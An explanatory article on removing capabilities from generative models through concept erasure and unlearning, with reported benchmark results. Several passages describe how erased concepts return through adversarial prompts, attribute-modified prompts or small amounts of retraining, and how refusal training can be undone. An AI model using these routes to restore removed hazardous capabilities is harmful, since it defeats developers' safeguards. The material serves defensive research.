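# Can one capability be removed from a generative model selectively and durably?

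## What would count as removing one capability and nothing else?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text, images or code and produce new examples. Much of this material comes from the open internet, so a model also learns things its developer would rather it did not. An image model learns to draw explicit pictures, and a language model learns some of what a person would need to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers have tried several ways to remove one such capability without changing the rest of the model.

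The target is the capability, concept or body of knowledge that the developer wants to remove. A neighbour is a benign concept, fact or skill that is closely related to the target and should survive, as vaccine research is to pathogen engineering. A removal is selective to the degree that it spares neighbours and general ability, and any loss of these is collateral damage. It is durable to the degree that the target stays removed when someone trains the model further. Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, developers cannot recall them after release.

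### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A modern model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with a number on each connection that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. These numbers are called weights, which NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to an input. Large models have billions of weights, and training sets them all by the same routine. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process doesn't assign each fact to a particular place, so developers can't look up the entry for Perl and delete it.

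Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text containing trillions of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make it answer in a company's house style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

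Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on. A 12,288 by 12,288 weight matrix, as in OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. LoRA leaves that matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, which might measure 12,288 by 4 and 4 by 12,288, so training adjusts only about 98,000 numbers. For GPT-3, the file that stores one customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and across the models tested, LoRA matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning. *S-LoRA* (2023) already put the number of such add-ons, for language and image models, in the hundreds of thousands. Retraining a downloaded model is therefore common, and most of it is benign fine-tuning, done by people with no interest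 in the target capability.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to draw by learning to clean up. During training, a program mixes random noise n into a picture x₀ in many small steps, so that at step t the mixture is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

where aₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At aₜ = 0.25, for example, the picture is at half strength and the noise at 0.87. The network receives the mixture together with a caption and has to estimate the noise. Subtracting that estimate and rescaling gives a guess at the original picture, as *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) sets out. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes a part of it, and repeats. There was never a picture underneath, so the estimates themselves supply one. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model at the centre of much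 of the research on image models, does all this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end.

A text encoder processes the prompt. It usually comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar lists of numbers. Cross-attention layers then let the words influence each region of the picture as it forms. This influence tends to be weak on its own, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced a way to strengthen it. The method trains one network both with and without captions, runs it both ways at each generation step, and amplifies the difference between the two outputs.

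guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At s = 1 the program follows the prompt, and larger values of s push the picture harder towards it. The program uses the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the rest of the noise-estimating network to turn the word "cat" into a picture of a cat, so an edit to any of these can stop cats from appearing.

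### Knowledge, skill and willingness

Ottawa being the capital of Canada is a fact, and a model that has learned it can produce the answer or at least pick it from a list. Writing a Perl program that runs is a skill. A model may complete sentences about Perl correctly and still write programs that crash, so the fair test is to run its programs. Willingness to answer is separate from both, since a model that refuses to name the capital of Canada may still have learned it. Counting only correct answers can't distinguish a model that lacks the fact from one that refuses to state it, because both score zero.

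The difference determines what a later user can recover. If training has changed only the model's willingness, the knowledge is still in the weights and the user only has to undo the refusal. If the knowledge is gone but the model can still reason about the subject, it may rebuild what it lost. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the example of a model that has lost particular chemical synthesis routes and reconstructs them from the harmless chemistry it kept. They argue for this reason that controlling a capability is harder than the older task of deleting someone's personal data, which at least consists of identifiable records. Image models have a rough counterpart to refusal. The word "cat" may no longer produce cats, even though the network could still draw one if something else guided it.

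The main approaches to removal differ in what they change.

- Concept erasure edits an image model so that it no longer draws a given thing, person or style. Many methods fine-tune the weights until a prompt for the target yields what a substitute prompt, or none, would have yielded; Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needed only the name of the concept to do it.
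- Unlearning edits a trained language model so that it loses given knowledge or skills. It usually continues training with two opposed aims, worse performance on text about the target and unchanged performance on other text.
- Safety fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. It acts on willingness, and whether it reaches anything deeper is an empirical question.
- Data filtering leaves material about the target out of the training data. It changes what the model learns in the first place, so it requires control of the training run, and for a model that already exists it means starting again.

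### The two-part criterion

Barez and colleagues define success in unlearning as a system that no longer shows or retains what the examples of the target contain, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. The weak word there is "unrelated". Hardly anyone expects an edit against bioweapons knowledge to damage a model's French. The hard cases are the related abilities, and a usable criterion has to name them and say how much loss is tolerable. In slightly simplified form, the one that Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, wrote down is

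ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε  and  max M(a(θ), f) ≤ τ, over all a in A(B) and all f in F.

Here θ₀ are the original weights and θ the edited ones. ΔU is the loss of performance on the abilities that should survive, and ε is the largest loss the developer will accept. M is the score on the target, which depends on how the model is modified after the edit, a, and on the question format, f. The set A(B) contains the modifications, including retraining, that fit within a budget B. The set F contains open questions, multiple-choice questions with four answers, and yes-or-no questions. In words, the retained abilities may lose at most ε, and performance on the target may reach at most τ under every retraining budget and every question format considered.

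Each half is trivial to meet alone. An untouched model meets the first perfectly, and a model with scrambled weights meets the second, at least until somebody retrains it. The maximum makes the second half strict, since a single format or retraining recipe that brings the target back is enough for failure. But A(B) and F contain only what the tester thought to include. U is limited in the same way, so a developer who leaves virology off the list of retained abilities will not detect damage to it.

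The budget B is needed because no removal is absolutely durable, so durability has to be measured by how much retraining it takes to restore the target. Someone with enough data and computing power can train a new model from scratch, target included, whatever was done to the old weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at most make harmful retraining onerous. Anything possible with 8 examples is also possible with 500, so a bigger budget never makes retraining harder. The informative figure is therefore the smallest budget at which the target returns above τ.

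That figure can't exceed the price of training a model from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates is now hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general-purpose system. In practice the limit is often much lower, because someone who wants the target capability can look for another downloadable model that still has it.

Early work did not always separate permanence from durability in this sense. Gandikota and colleagues described their erasure as permanent and impossible to circumvent, even for a user who has the weights. That is a fair contrast with an output filter, which such a user can switch off, but it does not account for retraining. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds durability as a third requirement for image models, alongside suppressing the target and preserving other pictures. The suppression should persist when users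 fine-tune the model on unrelated subjects. Tamper resistance is a stricter requirement, because the suppression must also withstand someone deliberately trying to restore the target.

### How researchers measure each part

Most studies of language models use two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of the target, and the retain set contains examples of what should survive. Researchers use both sets to edit the model through training, then check the result with separate test questions. To measure durability, they run a relearning test, retraining the edited model on a stated amount of data and measuring how much of the target returns.

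The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. WMDP is a proxy benchmark, meaning that it tests less dangerous material in place of the harmful capability. Publishing questions about the real hazard would help an attacker, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazard, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and they removed whatever they judged sensitive. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

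That supports WMDP as a measure of knowledge, within limits that Li and colleagues state. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the pieces into a working sequence of steps. Others could also draw WMDP's boundary elsewhere. It treats expert-level virology as knowledge to remove and general biology as knowledge to keep, but a virologist might well call expert-level virology a neighbour that should be kept. Li and colleagues accept that such knowledge has legitimate uses, and suggest that developers serve the unedited model to approved researchers.

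Tests of what survives tend to be coarser. As is typical of current practice, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's documents as the forget set, Wikipedia text as the retain set, and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, to measure retained ability. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a fall from 50% to guessing in one of them moves the average by less than half a point. An edit can therefore wipe out a neighbouring capability and leave the score almost unchanged. *RippleBench* (2025) makes the related criticism that scoring only "forget" against "retain" misses the gradient of damage in between.

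For images, the most direct measure is classifier accuracy. A separate recognition network labels the edited model's pictures, and the share of "cat" prompts that yield a recognisable cat should fall while the share of "dog" prompts that yield a dog should stay the same. Two other measures track general quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the average and spread of the features that a recognition network extracts from a batch of generated pictures and a batch of reference pictures. Lower is better, and zero means that the two batches match on those statistics. The CLIP score measures how closely a picture's CLIP numbers agree with those of its prompt, and on benign prompts higher is better. Neither measure is good at detecting the loss of a related concept. FID describes a whole batch, so a model that can no longer draw dogs or cats can still score well if few of the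 test prompts ask for dogs.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to remove Perl programming from a language model but keep Python and the command-line language Bash. The pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the program runs correctly, may fall by less than 0.10 for each of the two languages kept. Prediction error on ordinary text may rise by less than 0.05 nats. A rise of 0.05 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next word falls by about 5% on average. Proud and Fram set these limits for their own Perl experiments. The remaining figures are invented. The ceiling τ for Perl is 0.15, the budget is 500 training examples, and the formats are writing a program and repairing a broken one.

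| Measurement | Original | Gentle edit | Harsh edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perl, writing | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Perl, repairing | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Perl after 8 examples, better format | – | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Perl after 500 examples, better format | – | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Python | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Bash | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Text error (nats) | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.09 |

The gentle edit passes the first part because it lowers the Python score by only 0.04 and the Bash score by 0.05, and adds 0.02 nats of loss. Its highest Perl score without retraining is 0.11, so a developer who stopped testing there would report a success. But retraining on eight examples raises the Perl score to 0.47, three times the ceiling, so the edit fails the second part. The harsh edit passes the second part because Perl stays at 0.12 through all 500 retraining examples, but it fails the first because it lowers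 Python by 0.27 and Bash by 0.28. Its Perl result also applies only to the budget tested, and resistance to retraining on 5,000 examples would have to be measured separately.

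## How is a concept erased from an image model, and what else goes with it?

The Perl example used invented scores, but researchers have measured the same choice between a gentle and a harsh edit on real image models, mostly Stable Diffusion. Two methods from 2023 show the basic ways to make the edit. ESD trains the model towards a new output, while UCE calculates new weights directly. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses ESD as a point of comparison, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE.

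### Training the model away from a concept: ESD

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is the method of Gandikota and colleagues that needs only the concept's name. It keeps one copy of the model frozen as a reference and trains another. To erase "cat", the program repeats four steps, 1,000 times in the original experiments.

1. The copy in training starts to draw a cat and stops partway, which leaves a noisy, half-finished picture.
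2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt "cat" and once with no prompt.
3. The program combines the two estimates into a training target.
4. It adjusts the copy in training so that its own estimate for "cat" moves closer to that target.

The training target is

estimate without prompt − λ · (estimate with "cat" − estimate without prompt).

The first term is the original model's prediction when the prompt is empty, and it keeps the result close to ordinary pictures. The difference in brackets is what the word "cat" adds to that prediction. ESD subtracts this difference, which classifier-free guidance would amplify, and λ sets how much is subtracted. If the prediction at one point in the picture is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "cat", the word adds 0.3, so at λ = 1 the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At λ = 0 the target would be 0.2, and the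 edited model would treat "cat" as an empty prompt.

Gandikota and colleagues derived the formula from a statement about probabilities. For the prompt "cat", the edited model should draw picture x with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(cat | x)^λ,

where both probabilities come from the original model. The more confidently that model would label a picture as a cat, the less likely the picture becomes. By Bayes' rule, log P(cat | x) equals log P(x | cat) − log P(x) plus a constant. The gradients of those two log probabilities correspond to the noise estimates with and without the prompt, which gives the difference in brackets.

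A larger λ pushes the training target further from anything the original model would have predicted, which can reduce picture quality. *Obliviate* (2026) measured this with a similar form of negative guidance in autoregressive image models, which generate a picture as a sequence of pieces. Stronger guidance generally erased more. In Liquid, a guidance scale of 2 to 3 suppressed the target well and kept FID close to the original model's, but in EMU3-Gen, larger values raised FID sharply.

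Which weights are trained also affects what else changes. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt names it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and images in other painters' styles changed little. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in many other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, which a model may draw even when the prompt contains no explicit words.

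ESD's objective refers only to the target concept, so nothing in it corrects for changes to other concepts. *CRCE* (2025) identifies this as ESD's main limitation. The same weights process "cat" and "tiger", so training the model to erase "cat" can also change how it draws tigers.

### Calculating new weights directly: UCE

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, does include such a term. It acts on two matrices in each cross-attention layer. The text encoder supplies every word of the prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. One matrix turns the embedding into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has influence, and the other turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced each matrix with the W that minimises

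Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² (over all i in E) + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖² (over all j in P).

W₀ is the old matrix and c is an embedding. E lists the concepts to erase, each with a substitute cᵢ*, and P lists the concepts to preserve. The first sum is small when the new matrix gives for "cat" the output that the old one gave for the substitute. The second is small when the output for every preserved concept stays as it was. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so the best W follows from one formula:

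W = (Σ W₀ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

The edit requires no training and takes less than a minute.

The second sum protects only the concepts on the preserve list, so the edit may also change others. Suppose the embedding of "tiger" is 0.8 times that of "cat" plus 0.6 times an independent direction u. If the edit shifts the output for "cat" by d and leaves the output for u alone, the output for "tiger" shifts by 0.8d, because the matrix is linear. Adding "tiger" to the preserve list can cancel that shift, but only if the output for u shifts by −1.33d, which changes unlisted concepts whose embeddings contain u.

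Gandikota and colleagues tested how far UCE scales by erasing some of 1,000 artists and preserving the rest. With 100 artists erased, FID was 15.1, against 14.5 for the original model, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.4 and the CLIP score fell to 21.1. The pictures had begun to change much earlier. The team used LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, to compare the original and edited models' pictures for the same prompt and starting noise. LPIPS rose from 0.05 with one artist erased to 0.22 with 50, while FID barely changed.

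### MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined a closed-form edit with training to erase up to 100 concepts at once. The text encoder mixes information between words, so the words around "puppy" also carry information about it. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first recalculates the cross-attention matrices so that the surrounding words give the outputs they would have given if the prompt had named a broader or generic concept.

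The next stage trains a separate LoRA add-on for each target. The program generates eight pictures of the target, outlines the object in each, and trains the add-on to reduce the influence of the target word inside the outline. Training concentrates on the later steps of generation, when little noise is left. The early steps determine only a vague shape that could be anyone, so changing them to erase the actor Paul Walker would also affect other people called Paul. A final closed-form calculation merges the add-ons. Training for each concept takes a lot of computation. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* also notes that MACE cannot be applied to autoregressive models because it relies on the denoising steps of diffusion.

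Receler and AdvUnlearn counter adversarial prompts, which are texts or optimised embeddings that make an edited model draw the target anyway. Both alternate between searching for such a prompt and training the model not to draw the target when given it. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses ESD's training objective but changes only small add-on modules, equal in size to 0.37% of the noise-estimating network. Training also penalises changes to parts of a picture where the target does not appear. If the target is a cat, this protects the sofa behind it but does not directly protect a tiger in a different picture.

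*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how this extra resistance affects picture quality. Adversarial prompts succeeded 73% of the time against a model from which ESD had erased nudity. Plain adversarial training cut that to 43%, but it worsened FID from 18.2 to 26.5, compared with 16.7 for the unedited model. The paper's own method, AdvUnlearn, adds a penalty for changing the noise estimates on a set of ordinary prompts. It also edits the text encoder instead of the noise-estimating network, which gave a better balance between resistance and picture quality in the paper's tests.

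### What the model should draw instead

A prompt for an erased concept still produces a picture, so the developer has to decide what that picture should be. UCE's developers replaced an artist's name with "art" and nudity with the empty prompt. MACE replaces a concept with its broader category where one exists. ESD has no explicit substitute, and *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the target into something entirely unrelated. The same paper reports that when the substitute is a broader concept, the edit also affects nearby concepts.

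The early papers checked selectivity mostly on general picture quality and a few other artists or objects. To find out whether the model can still generate the concepts most similar to the erased one, researchers need a test designed around those concepts.

### How much the neighbours lose

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Google, built such a test in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts and pairs each target with related ones, such as tigers and cheetahs for "cat", or Cézanne for Van Gogh. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated ten pictures for each prompt. The table gives the percentage that CLIP recognised as the prompted concept, averaged over 10 objects and 15 artists. Lower figures are better for targets and their synonyms, and higher ones for neighbours.

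| Method | Object targets | Synonyms of object targets | Object neighbours | Artist targets | Artist neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

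When objects were erased, four of the methods each reduced performance on neighbouring concepts by about 20 points, although Receler removed far more of the target than ESD did. UCE reduced it by only 2.3 points, but the edited model still drew the target 41.8% of the time and its synonyms, such as "kitten" for "cat", 68.3% of the time. UCE is therefore the only option for a developer who can accept at most a ten-point loss on neighbours, but it is unsuitable if the target must appear less than 20% of the time.

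The trade-off is clearer for artists' styles. Methods that remove more of the target style also do more damage to its neighbours, and the order from most to least on both measures is Receler, AdvUnlearn, ESD, MACE, UCE. UCE leaves 12 points more of the target than Receler does, but preserves 38 points more of the neighbours. Painters of the same school share much of what makes their pictures recognisable, which probably explains why their styles are so hard to separate. Some objects are hard to separate too. In a group of targets that included goldfish, with guppies and koi as neighbours, Receler cut neighbour accuracy from 92.1% to 36.7%.

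UCE also does some damage to neighbours that its good score on them doesn't reflect. A picture can be recognisable as a tiger and still have misplaced legs, so Amara and colleagues used a second model, trained on people's ratings, to score how free pictures were of visual defects. After they erased "cat", the score for related pictures fell from 87.7 to 72.4 under UCE, slightly lower than under MACE or AdvUnlearn. Eleven people also compared pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived, and judged the original model's pictures better overall and less distorted than UCE's.

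Adding a concept's neighbours to the list of things to retain only partly protects them. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the retain set one at a time, the neighbours improved but did not fully recover, and the cat gradually came back. This is presumably because a model needs much of the same information to generate all these animals. Adding unrelated concepts such as houses and boats did not prevent the distortions. The conflict between erasing a concept and preserving its neighbours therefore appears within a single edit as well as between methods.

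### How damage spreads from one concept to another

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped these effects across 25 concepts in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased each concept in turn, with the empty prompt as the substitute, and generated 500 pictures of every concept. They then counted how often the right concept was among a recognition network's top five predictions. The results form a graph in which an arrow from one concept to another shows how much erasing the first damages the second.

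Erasing a concept mostly damages closely related concepts. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, damaged the model's images of other dogs but left those of most vehicles and instruments almost unchanged. Erasing one concept may also damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first. A single similarity score for the pair can't capture this difference, which makes it harder to decide in advance which related concepts to test.

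"Oboe" and "bell cote", a small structure that holds church bells, did not fit the pattern. They lost accuracy whatever was erased, even when the target was Taylor Swift. About 60% of the original model's pictures of them were recognisable, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". A developer who tests only close neighbours of the erased concept, or only popular subjects, would miss this loss.

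Bui and colleagues then varied the substitute for each of five targets, trying a synonym, two related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least effectively. Unrelated substitutes did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Turning "English springer" into its general category, "dog", still harmed the other breeds. The best results came from a close relative that was not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck". Close substitutes presumably do less damage because a smaller change in the output requires a smaller change in the weights.

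Choosing the right related concept by hand is impractical for a long list of targets, so a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE) automates the search. At each training step, AGE selects a substitute that is either one of the 100 concepts whose embeddings are closest to the target's or a mixture of them. It favours a substitute that differs from the edited model's current output for the target, which rules out synonyms, and that the edit has already disturbed, which suggests it is closely related to the target. It then trains the model's output for the target towards that substitute and penalises further change to the substitute itself.

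In the main test, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten everyday object classes at once and checked whether the model could still draw the other five. An image classifier's first guess was correct for 78.0% of the original model's pictures of those five. This fell to 73.6% after erasure with AGE, 47.4% with MACE, 41.2% with ESD and 23.4% with UCE. All four methods suppressed the erased classes in at least 95% of pictures. AGE's advantage over ESD was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where accuracy fell from 81.7% to 62.5% with AGE and 53.5% with ESD. The ten classes, which include churches, parachutes and golf balls, are not closely related, so the test measures damage to unrelated objects better than it measures whether a method spares similar ones.

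UCE comes last here but spared neighbours best on EraseBench, probably largely because it erased less there. It left the target in 41.8% of EraseBench's object pictures, but removed all five targets completely in this test. Erasing five concepts together is also a larger edit than erasing one. UCE's high neighbour score on EraseBench may therefore reflect a light edit more than a precise one. Substitutes in general also call for caution. When Amara and colleagues used "Post-Impressionism" in place of Van Gogh and "Internet meme" in place of Grumpy Cat, the neighbours' pictures did not consistently improve.

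### Why a broad concept survives its own erasure

Many concepts that developers want to remove are broader than "cat", and a model may still generate a broad concept when prompted with the name of something narrower within it. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* using SEE, a benchmark of 5,056 prompts. SEE groups 79 everyday objects into 11 categories and combines each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". They compared six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn.

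When models edited to erase "vehicle" were prompted for particular vehicles, such as cars and bicycles, CLIP still detected vehicles in 92% to 95% of the pictures, depending on the method, against 96% for the original model. In seven of the 11 categories, every method left the erased category visible in more than 80% of such pictures. The methods worked best on kitchen and indoor objects, where the figure was about 57% to 66%. All of these methods start from a word or short phrase, and changing what a model produces for "vehicle" evidently has little effect on what it produces for "bicycle".

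Adding an adjective can be enough to get round an erasure. In one example, all six methods stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". Across each target and its variants, the model still drew the target in 23% to 34% of pictures. Accuracy on everything outside the target fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest losses on concepts close to the target. This damage is more widespread than Bui and colleagues found. SEE's prompts combine an object with up to three attributes, so they may reveal a loss of control over details that a one-word prompt would miss.

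In some of these losses, an attribute moves to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues prompted the models for a target with an attribute beside an object that should survive, such as a wooden bench beside a bird. After the bench was erased, a model might draw a wooden bird. The surviving object took on the target's attribute in 35% of pictures from the original model and in 52% to 61% after erasure, with UCE having the lowest rate of the erasure methods. FID is unlikely to detect this, since a picture of a wooden bird can be sharp and attractive.

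Erasing a concept's variants as well as the concept itself helps, but it works better in sequence than all at once. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and its 63 variants in a single edit, the models still generated couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, though two of the methods still produced couch-like objects. This approach also requires a list of the variants, which is easy to write for couches but much harder for violence, since violence can appear as a riot, a gunfight or a pool of blood.

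### Erasing a broad concept without naming its parts

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tried to find the parts of a concept automatically. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained the target concept, and generated a picture from each. To isolate what the target added, they subtracted the CLIP embedding of the picture without it from that of the picture with it. They grouped these differences into clusters, 16 for a broad concept such as violence, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. They then optimised an artificial prompt for each prototype so that the prompt's CLIP embedding matched it.

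The method acts while the model is drawing and leaves the weights unchanged. The program looks for the prototype closest to the user's prompt and, if it is close enough, subtracts its influence:

new estimate = ordinary guided estimate − β · (estimate with prototype − estimate without prompt).

The second term uses the same subtraction as ESD. If no prototype is close enough, that term drops out and the image is exactly what the original model would have produced, which gives the method an advantage on subjects far from the target. Subjects close to the target are harder, because a harmless prompt that resembles the target could activate a prototype.

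Cai and colleagues tested their method on 4,703 prompts known to elicit hateful, violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate pictures. It cut the share that a detector flagged from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 12.2% for ESD and 5.7% for the best competing method. They also erased the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso and compared pictures in other styles before and after. Their method changed those pictures less than any of the five competing methods did, with an LPIPS of 0.18, against 0.33 for ESD. However, it also changed the target styles less than four of the competing methods did, and its FID was worse, at 49.2, compared with 36.5 for ESD and 25.4 for RECE, a successor to UCE. These FID values come from only 1,000 pictures per method, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

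The main experiments did not use EraseBench or SEE, so they did not measure the effect on harmless concepts close to violence or nudity, such as medical illustration or classical sculpture. They did include three sets of adversarial prompts, which succeeded between 7% and 15% of the time. Fine-tuning an edited model can bring erased concepts back, but the evaluation did not test retraining. For an open-weight model, that test would hardly matter, because a user could restore the target without any training by running the original weights without the subtraction.

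## How is knowledge or a skill unlearned from a language model?

Unlearning in a language model usually starts from a forget set of documents, which for Perl would be scripts and manuals. Concept erasure can start from a name, but the word "Perl" covers very little of what a language model has learned about Perl. The simplest unlearning method trains the model to assign low probability to the documents in the forget set, and much of the later work tries to limit the damage this does to the model.

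### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs the ordinary training routine on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that each step makes the correct next word less probable. If p(y | x) is the probability that the edited model gives to continuation y after text x, training minimises

average of log p(y | x) over the forget set + average of −log p(y | x) over the retain set.

The first term of the loss falls as the target text becomes less probable. The second, the retain term, is the usual prediction error on text the model should still predict well. Some versions omit the retain term.

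The first term has no minimum. Lowering the probability of an answer from 0.5 to 0.01 takes log p from −0.7 to −4.6, and lowering it to 0.0001 takes it to −9.2. The model would then almost never give the answer, but training still pushes as hard as before, and the weights drift further from the ones that produced sensible text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this catastrophic collapse. The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A Llama 2 model is first fine-tuned on all the authors, and unlearning should then make it behave like a model that never learned the selected ones. When the researchers removed 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to this goal at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse, with or without a retain term. Stopping early would help, but they found no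 pattern in when to stop.

Knowledge from pretraining is no easier to remove this way. Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, tried a gradient-ascent method called LLMU on the open-weight model Zephyr-7B. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), explains that gradient ascent starts a new training path instead of retracing the original one, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

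### NPO: a push that weakens

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation, or NPO, to prevent the collapse. It compares the edited model's probability p with the original model's probability p₀ for the same text, and minimises

(2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set.

This loss approaches zero as p does, and cannot fall below it. Its gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example,

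w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO has the same gradient as gradient ascent. With β = 1, w drops to 0.02 once a text has become a hundred times less probable, so further training on that text has little effect. With β = 0.1, w would still be 0.77, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

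Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested on TOFU, only NPO with a retain term convincingly removed 10% of the authors while preserving most of the model's other abilities. Increasing the weight of the retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model replies in a fluent sentence with the wrong name. However, the model had only recently learned about these authors, and from a small dataset. Facts that appear in thousands of pretraining documents may be much harder to separate from the model's other knowledge.

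### RMU: scrambling the model's internal state

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, acts inside the model instead of on its output. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer passes a list of numbers, the activation, on to the next layer. RMU minimises

average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over target tokens + α · average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retained tokens.

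h(t) is the edited model's activation for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, fixed throughout training. The first term pushes every activation on target text towards the same meaningless point, c·u, and the second keeps activations on other text close to their original values. The number c sets how far that point is from the origin, and α sets the weight of the second term.

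How far the activations are pushed matters more than the random direction they are pushed in. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, and Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the activations larger. Later layers apparently can't process activations of that size, and the edited model may produce gibberish when asked about the target.

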